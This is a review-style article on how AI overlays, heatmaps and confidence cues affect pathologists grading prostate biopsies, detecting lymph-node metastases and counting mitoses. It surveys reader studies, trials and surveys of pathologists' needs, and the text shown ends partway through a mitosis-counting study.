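# Explanations and confidence cues in AI decision support for pathologists

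## How pathologists read slides and where AI help enters

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, and their report usually settles whether a patient has cancer and how aggressive it looks. Many hospitals now scan the slides and read them on a screen. AI systems can mark suspicious regions on the scans, propose a grade, lay a heatmap over the tissue or show their confidence as a percentage. Some of these products, including Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, already have regulatory approval for detecting cancer (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*). Heatmaps and percentages are supposed to help pathologists judge whether the AI's result is right, but they could also make pathologists more likely to accept the result whether or not it is right.

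### One prostate biopsy, from needle to report

When doctors suspect prostate cancer, a urologist uses a hollow needle to take thin cores of tissue from the prostate. *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, a Dutch nationwide study, describes a systematic scheme that usually takes ten to twelve cores. The laboratory fixes each core in formalin, embeds it in wax, cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a whole-slide image, a digital scan of the full glass slide that the pathologist views by zooming in and out.

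These images are very large. The median core in *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists* was 11.9 mm long, which is nearly 48,000 pixels at a common scanning resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel. A diagnostic monitor 2,560 pixels wide shows about a nineteenth of that length at full detail, so the pathologist has to navigate. *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy* describes two phases, a pass at low magnification to find what matters and then a closer look at selected spots.

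Chakraborty, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Visual attention analysis of pathologists examining whole slide images of Prostate cancer*, logged what 13 pathologists had on screen while each viewed five slides. The pathologists spent an average of 103 seconds per slide, most often at 10× magnification, and the areas where they lingered overlapped well with the tumour a specialist had outlined (a correlation of 0.714). Viewing times for five slides picked by a specialist are weak evidence of speed in a busy clinic, and the software did not track eye movements. Thai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PathoGaze1.0*, tracked pathologists' eyes as they read lymph-node slides. They describe navigation error, a mistake peculiar to this kind of reading, in which the pathologist never brings the tumour on screen at a magnification that would reveal it. One reader misdiagnosed a slide without ever looking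 at its 0.27 mm tumour. An AI mark on the right spot could prevent such errors, but it is less clear how a mark would affect a pathologist who looks at the right glands and misjudges them.

Cancerous glands tend to be small and crowded, with enlarged nuclei and prominent nucleoli (dark bodies inside the nucleus), and the pathologist looks for such features until there are enough for a safe diagnosis. When there aren't enough, the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry, a stain in which antibodies colour a chosen protein. In the prostate, the stain usually targets basal cells, which surround benign glands and are lost in cancer. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, point out that, in rare cases, benign glands don't stain for basal cells and cancers do.

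Chatrian, Colling and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies*, report that pathologists order immunohistochemical stains in 25 to 50% of cases, depending on the institution. They used stopwatches at their British teaching hospital and found that reporting an average case took 17.9 minutes without the stain and 33.4 minutes with it. The laboratory usually needs one to three days to prepare the stain. They also sorted the doubtful spots by the pathologist's reason for ordering. Of 187 short stretches that already looked like cancer, the pathologists called 168 cancer once they had the stain; of 144 that looked odd but probably benign, they called 6 cancer. Pathologists' sense of doubt therefore seems informative, although the final call was not independent of the first impression.

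According to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, international guidelines call for the final report to give, for every core, the tumour length, the percentage of the core involved, any invasion along nerves and the proportion of one particular growth pattern.

### Gleason grades, and why experts disagree on them

That growth pattern belongs to the Gleason system, which grades prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025) give the current rules in *Current grading of prostate cancer*. Pattern 3 consists of separate, well-formed glands. In pattern 4 the glands are fused, poorly formed or cribriform (a sheet of cells with sieve-like holes). Pattern 5 has hardly any glands, only single cells, cords or solid fields, sometimes with dead tissue at the centre. Pathologists no longer report patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies.

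On a biopsy, the Gleason score is the grade of the most common pattern plus the highest grade among the other patterns. Pathologists then sort the scores into five grade groups.

| Grade group | Gleason score | Typical make-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Separate, well-formed glands |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mostly pattern 3, some pattern 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Mostly pattern 4, some pattern 3 |
| 4 | 4 + 4, 3 + 5 or 5 + 3 = 8 | The most mixed group |
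| 5 | 9 or 10 | Pattern 5 alone or with pattern 4 |

Suppose the cancer in a core is 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5. The first number in the score is 3, the pattern covering the largest area. The second is 5, because on a biopsy even a tiny amount of a higher pattern replaces the second most common one. The score is therefore 3 + 5 = 8, grade group 4. If another pathologist reads that 2% as poorly formed pattern 4, the score is 3 + 4 = 7, grade group 2. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders work through a similar case, with 4% of the tumour in dispute, where one reading might allow active surveillance (regular checks instead of treatment) and the other would mean treatment. They describe such cases as part of daily practice.

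Specialists also disagree on these calls. Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, analysed the votes of 23 internationally recognised experts in urological pathology on 87 biopsies. In 36 of them (41%), no grade received two-thirds of the votes. The most common problem, in 13 cases, was a slanting cut, which can make a well-formed gland look poorly formed and so turn 3 + 3 into 3 + 4. In 7 cases the experts differed over whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 took up more of the tumour, in 8 over whether a small remnant of pattern 3 should count, and in 6 over whether a little pattern 5 was present. The organisers had included many difficult, high-grade cases, and the experts graded photographs rather than whole slides, so disagreement in routine practice is probably lower. Still, any panel will disagree when it has to divide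 a continuous range of shapes by eye, so many difficult biopsies have no agreed grade to check an AI's grade against.

### Other tasks where AI assists

In breast cancer, pathologists search lymph nodes for metastases, deposits that have spread from the original tumour. Thai and colleagues give the size classes: macrometastases measure more than 2 mm, micrometastases more than 0.2 and up to 2 mm, and isolated tumour cells 0.2 mm or less. In *Survey of XAI in digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström (2020) observe that normal nodes take longer to search because pathologists can sometimes stop at the first deposit.

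Other tasks involve counting or estimating. Grading breast cancer includes counting mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. Before a genetic test, the pathologist estimates the percentage of cells in the sample that are cancerous, because the test can miss a mutation if that percentage is too low. For Ki-67, a protein present in cells that are preparing to divide, the laboratory stains the slide and the pathologist works out what share of tumour nuclei are stained. A pathologist can quickly check a mitotic figure that an AI tool has marked, but must either recount the nuclei to check a Ki-67 result of 23% or take it on trust.

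### How a slide-level model works, and where it enters

A whole-slide image is too big for a neural network to process in one piece. Blilie and colleagues' prostate model follows the usual way round this. One network finds the tissue, and a program cuts it into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each about a quarter of a millimetre across, and discards any with less than 10% tissue. An encoder, a network that has learned to summarise images, turns each patch into a list of numbers, *h*. A further layer gives each patch a weight, *a*, and adds the lists into one description of the whole slide:

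*z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ, where the weights sum to 1.

A final layer computes the Gleason patterns from *z*. Developers can train all this using only the slide's diagnosis, without anyone outlining glands. Blilie and colleagues trained ten versions and ran each three times per slide. They took the most common of the 30 Gleason scores as the result and the median cancer probability as the slide's probability. A threshold turns that probability into a label of "cancer" or "benign". A lower threshold results in fewer missed cancers but more false alarms.

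AI can enter the workflow before the pathologist reads the slide. Chatrian and colleagues' tool looks for ambiguous glands and orders the special stain in advance, which they estimate would save about 11 minutes per case. Other systems move likely cancers up the worklist or separate out slides that seem benign. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* tested Paige Prostate on 600 biopsy samples from 100 patients; the system's "benign" label meant a slide needed no further review.

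AI can also show its output on screen while the pathologist reads the slide, or provide a second check afterwards. Blilie and colleagues tested an AI check after the initial read, using past slides for which pathologists had ordered the special stain. With thresholds set to favour sensitivity, the model would have avoided 44.4%, 42.0% and 20.7% of the stains at three sites without missing a cancer, although no pathologist acted on its output. The timing affects how AI errors get through. If AI filters slides beforehand, a pathologist may never see the one it got wrong. If AI gives advice during the read, the pathologist may accept it without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. If AI is used afterwards, the pathologist has at least already made a judgement.

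### Result, explanation and confidence on one biopsy

For the core described earlier, with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5, an AI assisting the pathologist might report grade group 4. It may also show a result overlay, which is its own output drawn on the slide. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), the overlay outlined pattern 3 glands in yellow, pattern 4 in orange and pattern 5 in red, and the system also gave the volume percentages and the grade. With such an overlay, the pathologist can go to the small red area and decide whether it is pattern 5.

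An explanation is extra information meant to show why the AI gave its result. It could be a heatmap, a colour layer that shows how strongly each part of the image influenced the model by some measure, such as the patch weights above. It could also be a list of criteria, such as "single cells, no gland formation" beside the red speck. An overlay can partly serve as an explanation too. Where a system works out the grade from the coloured areas, the overlay accounts for the grade, but it doesn't show why the speck is red rather than orange.

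A confidence cue shows the AI's confidence in a finding as a number, colour or label, such as "grade group 4, 62%" or a grey outline around the speck to mark it as doubtful. The number is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the AI is right at that confidence level.

The literature often groups explanations and confidence cues together. Innani and colleagues count a segmentation map or a Gleason grade as an output that people can inspect directly, which fits the distinction here, but they list calibrated probabilities as a form of explanation alongside heatmaps. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues likewise argue for treating uncertainty as part of explanation, because both help physicians assess AI results critically. But a confidence of 62% doesn't explain why the model assigned grade group 4, and a heatmap can look just as convincing on a wrong grade as on a right one. If a study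 shows pathologists both at once, researchers can't tell which one had an effect.

If a pathologist has settled on grade group 2 and changes to 4 after seeing the AI's output, that change is reliance. Trust is what she says or feels about the AI's dependability, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. She may rate the system poorly and still follow it.

### How researchers test AI help

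The standard test is a reader study, in which several pathologists read the same cases with and without AI. Researchers score the readings against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For cancer detection, the main score is sensitivity, the share of true cancers that the reader calls cancer. It is paired with specificity, the share of benign cases that the reader calls benign. On the 600 samples, Paige Prostate reached a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.93.

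Grades need a score that counts near misses as near. Weighted kappa does this, and also allows for agreement by luck. In its quadratic form,

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of grades) ÷ (average squared gap expected if the grades were paired at random).

Suppose the reference standard for ten biopsies has two in each grade group. One reader matches eight and swaps a 2 with a 3. The average squared gap is (1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2, compared with 4 expected by chance, so κ with quadratic weights is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.95. Another reader also matches eight but swaps a 2 with a 4, which raises the average squared gap to (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.8 and lowers κ to 0.80. Linear weights use the gap itself instead of its square, and they often give a lower κ for the same readings. In Bulten and colleagues' external test, the expert panel scored 0.819 with quadratic weights and 0.677 with linear ones.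 Egevad and colleagues give the customary labels, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but these are hard to interpret without knowing which weights were used.

In a crossover design, every pathologist reads the cases both with and without AI. Half start with AI and half without, and a washout period of some weeks gives them time to forget the cases before they switch. Bulten and colleagues instead had all 14 readers grade 100 biopsies without AI first, then grade them again with AI at least three months later. With this fixed order, anything else that improves the second read, such as practice with the viewer or a faint memory of the case, inflates the apparent benefit of AI. Three of the 14 expected to have done better because they were more used to the viewer. The gain remained when those three were excluded, which is somewhat reassuring.

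Bulten and colleagues also mixed in 60 new biopsies to check for a second-read effect, and the readers did well on these with AI assistance. I find this check of limited help because the readers never graded the new biopsies without AI. The AI alone also scored higher on them, so they may have been easier. They suggest randomising the order in future.

The reference standard can also bias a study. In Bulten and colleagues' study, three uropathologists outside the reading panel set the standard by grading separately and then resolving their differences. If the readers under test had set it, each reader's own unassisted grades would have been part of the standard, and mistakes they shared would have counted as correct. If they had set it while seeing the AI's output, the standard would have been biased towards the AI, and every reader who followed the AI would have appeared to improve.

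## What pathologists say they need from AI help

The most detailed evidence on what pathologists want from AI comes from a team at Google working on an assistant for grading prostate biopsies. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions. The pathologists wanted to know in advance what the tool was good and bad at, whose medical standards it followed and what it was designed to do, not just the reasons for particular predictions. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards, and how well those fit with their own, when asking for a second opinion.

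The team then tried to supply this information in introductory slides, described in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021). They wrote the slides for 20 pathologists, who graded biopsies with and without the assistant over eight weeks. Seventeen of the pathologists gave feedback afterwards. Including the requests and complaints from later surveys, pathologists' wishes fall into five kinds.

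| Request | Example | What it concerns | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and blind spots | How well does it grade crushed tissue? | The tool | Test results for each type of case |
| Training data | Who graded the slides it learned from? | The tool | A description of the data and the graders |
| Over-calling and under-calling | Does it tend to grade too high? | The tool | Error rates in each direction |
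| Reasons for one result | Why is this speck pattern 5? | One case | A heatmap or a list of criteria |
| Fit with the viewer | Can I hide the overlay? | The software | Changes to the display |

### Questions about the tool as a whole

Cai and colleagues first gave pathologists standard performance figures, which didn't help much. Pathologists couldn't use them to decide when to rely on the AI, partly because they didn't know how often they made each kind of mistake themselves. Suppose a pathologist and a tool each agree with specialists on 75% of biopsies. Those figures don't help her judge who is right when she puts a biopsy in grade group 2 and the tool puts it in grade group 1. If specialists had sided with the tool in 70 of 100 past biopsies where pathologists and the tool disagreed in this way, she would have a reason to look again.

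The team found a disagreement of this kind where the model did better than general pathologists, who tended to grade some grade group 1 cancers as grade group 2. It added a rule to the slides telling pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it was grade group 1. Participants rated this the most useful part of the material. Nine of the 17 mentioned it in their feedback, and with AI those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, against 72% for the other eight. Without AI the figures were 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and don't claim that the rule caused the gain. People who remember instructions may also pay more attention to the AI in other ways. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the nine were better at spotting the tool's mistakes, since the rule only told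 them when to lean towards it.

Pathologists also asked how well the assistant did on tissue they find hard, such as cribriform glands and damaged samples. The team couldn't answer at first because its labels recorded little besides Gleason grades, which were all the model needed for training. When the model stopped improving, the team added finer labels and could then answer the question.

Pathologists wanted to know who had supplied the "correct" grades in the training data. Learning that it was specialists in urological pathology changed how some participants treated the tool. One said that without this background they might have been more apt to ignore the model in favour of their own first impression. That is a sensible response to a good reference standard, but it would make a pathologist readier to follow the AI on every biopsy, including those it gets wrong. Patients seem to have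 similar priorities. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 130 patients and nine clinicians who weren't pathologists. Respondents cared more about how the AI was tested and how it compared with a pathologist than about how it was developed.

Pathologists also reacted much more strongly to missed tumour than to false alarms. They reasoned that they would see a false alarm and dismiss it, but nothing would draw their attention to a miss. The team retuned the model to put more weight on finding every patch of tumour. Some pathologists found it particularly alarming when the AI over-called pattern 5. In the core from the previous section, 2% of pattern 5 is enough to move the patient from grade group 2 to grade group 4.

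Finally, they wanted to be warned about mistakes that no human would make. For example, the model might split a single gland down the middle and mark one half as cancer, because it had learned visual patterns but not how glands grow. A few participants said they were less startled by such errors after reading about them.

### Reasons for a single result

Pathologists also want reasons, especially when the AI disagrees with them. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues give the example of a tool that marks a region as benign when the pathologist thinks it is probably malignant. She would need to know more about why before she could accept or reject the result. According to *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*, a 2026 review, clinicians want explanations that they can check against their own expertise. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Causability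 in Digital Pathology*, argue for interfaces that let pathologists ask "what-if" questions, such as whether the grade would still be 4 if the AI ignored the red speck. They didn't survey pathologists to see how many want such interfaces.

A request for a heatmap is of this kind. On the same core, a heatmap could show the pathologist that the speck strongly influenced the result, so she would know where to look. It couldn't show her whether the tool often mistakes poorly formed pattern 4 for pattern 5, or whether the specialists who graded its training slides would have called the speck pattern 5. She needs results from many other biopsies for that.

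Innani and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one case and global if it concerns the model's behaviour across a whole set of cases. They use "transparency" to mean disclosing facts about the system, including its known failures and how well it does on different groups. Most of what the Google team's pathologists asked for was transparency, but Innani and colleagues find that most explanation methods in the field are local. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into local explanations, the only kind of request in the table that a heatmap can help with.

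Part of the reason is that developers were the first users of these methods, and they use explanations differently. A developer wants to know why the model fails so that she can change it. If the heatmaps for many misread slides highlight blurred areas, she can add blurred slides to the training data. A pathologist can't change the model. She is examining one patient's biopsy, and her job, as Pocevičiūtė and colleagues describe it, is to spot the error and correct it. A clue that helps a developer across a thousand slides may be too weak to help a pathologist decide about a single slide.

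Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also describe a third group, the staff who check how a tool performs on their own laboratory's slides and whether it gets worse over time. Such checks would answer much of what pathologists want to know about the tool as a whole, so a hospital could supply some of this information without the vendor. The answers would still need to be put in terms that doctors use. When Cai and colleagues asked engineers on another project what went into their model, one replied "images and metadata". The researchers got a more useful answer when they asked which facts a doctor would normally consider that the model never receives.

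### Surveys, and what changes with daily use

Larger surveys go into less detail. Sarwar, Dent and colleagues (2019), in *Physician perspectives on integration of artificial intelligence into diagnostic pathology*, received responses from 487 pathologists in 54 countries, and Heinz, Echle and colleagues (2022), in *The future of artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, surveyed several groups with a stake in the technology. *Computational pathology in 2030*, a forecasting study, searched for surveys published up to August 2022 and found nine. Because these mostly asked about general opinions, the algorithms people used or the applications that looked promising, and mixed participants with very different backgrounds and experience, they are a poor guide to what should appear on the screen beside a slide.

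*A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey from China, conducted in August 2024 with 224 pathologists from more than 120 hospitals. Their main worry was possible diagnostic errors, which 194 (87%) named as a limitation. The need for high-quality slides was named by 167 (75%). Just over half, 122, said they trusted the AI's results. Of these, 113 cited faster diagnosis and 113 cited a lighter workload as reasons, but neither is evidence that the results are right. Another 98 weren't sure whether to trust AI, mostly because they had no experience of it and doubted its accuracy.

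Only 85 of the 224 respondents had used such a tool. The other 139 were describing what they expected, and the survey gave everyone a short introduction to AI's advantages and limitations before asking about their attitudes, which may have shaped the answers. The team recruited through a cervical cancer research network and then through participants' contacts, so the sample may not represent Chinese pathologists in general. Experience with AI seems to matter. After adjustment for knowledge, attitudes and type of hospital, people who had never used AI had about 2.5 times the odds of wanting to use it, although the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.6).

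The 85 who had used a tool were more specific. Of these, 49 had come across inaccurate results, and their main complaints were accuracy, the quality of digital slides and an unfamiliar way of reading. Unfamiliarity is a problem of fit with the viewer, and it could discourage a pathologist from using even an accurate tool. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), which describes a prototype diagnosis system, also reports that it is hard to persuade pathologists to move from manual diagnosis to AI-based methods. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 79 of the 85 users said they verified the AI's results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the users reported it themselves.

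In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) surveyed pathologists who had used Paige Prostate in routine work at three English hospitals. Eight of the 11 responded, each of whom had reported at least 50 biopsies with the AI. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis, when the AI flagged nothing suspicious, as its most useful function. They were less comfortable with its grades. Five found the Gleason output easy to interpret, two didn't and one was neutral. Three were concerned that it might influence their own grading, three weren't and two were neutral. All eight would use the AI again, but they were volunteers with an interest in it, and the study team included staff from Paige.

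The case results give some reason for caution about the function that the pathologists liked best. In one phase, at two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. The AI flagged nothing in 54 cases, but the final diagnosis wasn't benign in 11 of them. Nine were atypical small acinar proliferation, a cluster of suspicious glands too small for a firm diagnosis, and two were cancer. In a later phase, when pathologists could look at the output whenever they liked, 6 of the 120 unflagged cases weren't benign, and all 6 were atypical small acinar proliferation. This lower rate is hard to interpret because the reference standard was the pathologist's final diagnosis with the AI's help, so a lesion that both missed would count as a correct benign result.

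Opinion and behaviour also differed. Only one of the eight agreed that AI might reduce requests for immunohistochemistry, yet the share of cases with a request fell at all three hospitals after AI was introduced, from 39% to 24% at the one with the most cases. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Even so, it is a reason not to treat pathologists' statements about AI, whether wishes or assurances, as a record of how they use it.

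### Does a tool have to explain itself?

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) considered this question for AI-based biomarkers, which are measurements that help doctors diagnose a disease, predict its course or choose a treatment. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 2025) describes four rounds of consultation and voting by 37 experts, with consensus set at 75% agreement. The panel classed three things as essential: a clear reference standard, good performance against it, and results that hold up across hospitals and scanners. It concluded that explainability "may not be mandatory". ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* lists explainability, along with fairness, cost and turnaround time, among the further aspects that ESMO recommends addressing.

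The panel recommended a set of "sanity checks" on the model. Developers can scramble what the model has learned and see whether its heatmaps change, as they should. They can remove the relevant tissue from an image and check that performance drops more than it does when they alter the background. They can also add blur or text to an image to see whether the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. All of these checks use explanations to test the tool before anyone adopts it, and none requires showing pathologists a heatmap. The panel was firmer about calibration, which it said developers should report.

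Innani and colleagues interpret the decision as reflecting the view that a reproducible tool, validated in clinical trials, can justify adoption without an account of how it reached every prediction. They also cite an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that current explanation methods often offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. Their own view is that explanations aren't always necessary but contribute strongly to trust, especially early in a tool's use, in high-stakes decisions and during regulatory review. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues consider effective explanation essential for wide clinical use because physicians have to assess results critically, but they warn that powerful explanations can produce too much trust. The disagreement depends largely on whether seeing an explanation makes a pathologist better at recognising a wrong result, which a consensus vote can't establish.

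The consensus also doesn't cover grading assistants. Its biomarkers range from counts of stained cells, which a pathologist can verify, to mutations she can't see, which the AI predicts from an H&E slide. She has the least to check an explanation against when the AI predicts a mutation, though that is also where an explanation might seem most valuable. The panel wants laboratories to confirm negative mutation predictions with the standard molecular test, unless studies have shown that the AI is at least as good.

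## AI marks that show where to look: metastases and mitotic figures

A pathologist can see a metastasis on an H&E slide, though she can't see a mutation. When an AI tool outlines a spot in a lymph node as tumour, she can zoom in and check the cells herself, without needing to know why the tool picked that spot.

A pathologist can usually reject a false outline quickly, but she can find a deposit the tool missed only by searching the whole slide. This is why the pathologists who tried Google's prostate assistant worried more about misses than about false alarms. The risk of misses also matters when interpreting time savings. A tool can save time by taking the pathologist straight to a deposit, which is fairly safe because she looks at it before deciding. It can also save time because she searches unmarked areas less carefully, which is safe only if the tool rarely misses anything.

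### Lymph nodes: the first reader studies

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues at Google tested such marks in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (2018). Six American pathologists, none of them a breast specialist, read 70 slides with and without a tool called LYNA, in a crossover design with at least four weeks between sessions. Of the slides, 24 had no tumour, 19 had micrometastases, 19 had macrometastases and 8 had only isolated tumour cells.

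LYNA scored small squares of tissue for the likelihood of tumour and outlined the suspicious regions, in cyan for high confidence and green for moderate confidence. The outlines ran slightly outside the predicted edge so that they wouldn't hide the border of the tumour. To avoid distracting readers, the display showed at most three regions per slide unless more than three were high-confidence.

With help from the AI tool LYNA, the pathologists found micrometastases in 104 of 114 readings (91%), compared with 95 (83%) without it. Their average time on these slides fell from 117 to 61 seconds. Results for macrometastases barely changed, since pathologists already found most of them quickly. LYNA outlined areas on 8 of the 24 tumour-free slides, mostly around immune cells, and the pathologists rejected all of these outlines.

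The pathologists also read the tumour-free slides faster, in 111 seconds instead of 137. Two-thirds of these slides had no outline, so the pathologists probably searched them less. Steiner and colleagues suggest that this saving depends on trust, which the pathologists probably built up during the sessions. They add that they couldn't test whether this trust was dangerous, because LYNA marked at least one region on every slide with a metastasis. The study therefore supports the claim that pathologists can reject false marks on lymph nodes, but it doesn't show whether they would find a metastasis that the tool missed.

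Even a correct mark didn't always help. LYNA outlined one small macrometastasis in green, but the tumour cells looked bland and the staining was poor. All six pathologists called the slide negative with AI, compared with four without it, so two missed a metastasis that they had found when reading without the mark. This is one slide, and the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that pathologists will recognise whatever the tool points out.

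A later study, *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, also found that AI saved time. Six pathologists read 80 slides, and AI cut the median time from 161 seconds to 111. AI again sped up the reading of tumour-free slides, from 179 seconds to 128, although false alarms reduced the saving.

### Lymph nodes in routine practice

Readers in an experiment know that their answers won't affect a patient. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the CONFIDENT-B trial, which tested AI on real diagnoses at University Medical Center Utrecht. The trial covered sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that drain the area of a breast tumour. Dutch guidelines call for a special stain when the pathologist finds no metastasis on the H&E slides, which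 makes many negative specimens expensive.

Between September 2022 and May 2023, the team alternated every two weeks between reading with and without AI, which gave 100 specimens with AI and 90 without. A commercial tool from Visiopharm outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low probability. The manufacturer warns that these colours reflect the network's output scores and that users shouldn't interpret them as confidence in the ordinary sense.

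The main outcome was how often pathologists needed the special stain to find a metastasis. They needed it for 10 of 25 specimens with metastases (40%) when they had AI and 15 of 34 (44%) when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. However, pathologists seldom need the stain to find macrometastases, and the group without AI happened to have 13 of these while the AI group had only 4. After adjusting for metastasis size, the team estimated that AI cut the risk of needing the stain by about a third (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). Some adjustment is clearly right, but the trial's main result depends on it, and 59 specimens is a small number to base it on.

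Pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases on the H&E slides with AI and 7 of 14 without. This fits the 2018 result, though the numbers are very small. They also seemed to work faster with AI, taking 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen instead of 6 minutes 4 seconds, but the team took only 27 stopwatch measurements, 23 of them from one pathologist.

Pathologists using AI overlooked two micrometastases. One was in tissue damaged by cautery, where the tool had marked nothing. The tool had outlined the other in yellow and orange, and Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist skipped these marks because of their colours. The pathologists had said that they checked every mark unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. There were about seven yellow marks per slide and an average of about nine slides per specimen. If the team's assumption is right, the time spent rejecting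 false marks adds up, and pathologists who skip the unlikely marks will sometimes miss a real metastasis.

The special stain revealed both misses. The laboratory still stained every specimen that looked negative on H&E, and about two-thirds of all specimens had no metastasis, so AI couldn't save much. The team estimates the saving at about €3,000, against €33,275 spent on stains during the trial. It proposes staining specimens that look negative with AI only if the patient had received treatment before surgery, because isolated tumour cells rarely matter otherwise. The tool marked 23 of 24 micrometastases, but the confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 79% to 99.9%. Using fewer stains would also make the true sensitivity harder to measure, because the stain reveals deposits that both the tool and the pathologist missed.

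The trial couldn't measure how often pathologists wrongly accepted an AI mark. When a pathologist reported tumour on the H&E slides, nobody ordered a stain to confirm it, so a wrongly accepted mark would have counted as a true metastasis. The team considers such errors highly unlikely, which is plausible given how easily the 2018 readers rejected false marks.

### Results from 2026

Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *AI for pathologists*, tested the same Visiopharm tool on 172 lymph-node slides covering 12 types of tumour. Its developers had trained it on breast and colon metastases. Six readers, one of them still in training, read the slides three times: first with the H&E alone, then with the three-colour map, then with the special stain. AI cut the average time from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds, but accuracy stayed at 93.3%. With the stain, readers took 26.2 seconds and were right 97.3%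 of the time.

Part of the 12.6-second total time saving that Vazzano and colleagues measured may come from practice. Every reader used AI in the second round, and Steiner and colleagues had found that readers were 12 to 23 seconds faster in their second session on most kinds of slide, with or without AI. Vazzano and colleagues also used the AI map, along with the H&E slide and the stain, to set the reference standard. That should have favoured the AI, which makes the lack of any gain in accuracy more convincing.

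In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists read 105 slides, first without AI and then with it. With AI, sensitivity rose from 77% to 87%, false positives fell from 10.8% to 7.5%, and the average time fell from 90 to 61 seconds. The largest gain was for isolated tumour cells, which pathologists found 70% of the time with AI and 40% without it. Because the reading with AI always came second, practice could also explain some of the gains. The company that sells LYDIA ran the study.

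Kalykakis and colleagues call LYDIA's display a heatmap, but its colours show where the model predicts tumour. Like the outlines, it shows the model's result and not what led to it.

*Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer* found no statistically significant time saving from AI masks in a pilot with two experts. The median time fell from 15 to 14 seconds for one expert and from 25 to 22 for the other. Both were already fast without AI, which left little time to save, so the result doesn't contradict the larger studies. It suggests that the benefit depends on how long the search takes without AI.

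### Counting mitotic figures

For a mitotic count, the pathologist chooses the area of the tumour with the most dividing cells and counts them there. Pathologists can disagree because they choose different areas, overlook dividing cells or mistake other cells for them. According to *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, the choice of area is a frequent cause.

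A mark on a single cell is harder to check than a mark on a metastasis. A dying cell or a dark, misshapen nucleus can look like a dividing cell, so a pathologist may examine a false mark and still accept it. In a 2020 study by Pantanowitz and colleagues, *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, 24 readers counted mitotic figures in 140 small fields of breast cancer with and without AI. With AI, 21 readers found more mitotic figures, but only 13 flagged fewer false ones. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cite an experiment in which experts failed to reject many false mitosis labels that researchers had planted.

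In *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*, Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2021) tested AI help with choosing the area to count separately from AI help with finding cells. Twenty-three veterinary pathologists counted mitotic figures in 50 skin tumours from dogs, in three stages at least three days apart. In the first stage, they worked without AI. In the second, the software placed a box of 2.37 mm² over the area where the AI had found the most mitotic figures, and the pathologists couldn't move it. In the third, they had the same box with dark green squares around predicted mitotic figures and light green squares around lookalikes, each with a confidence value between 0.01 and 1.

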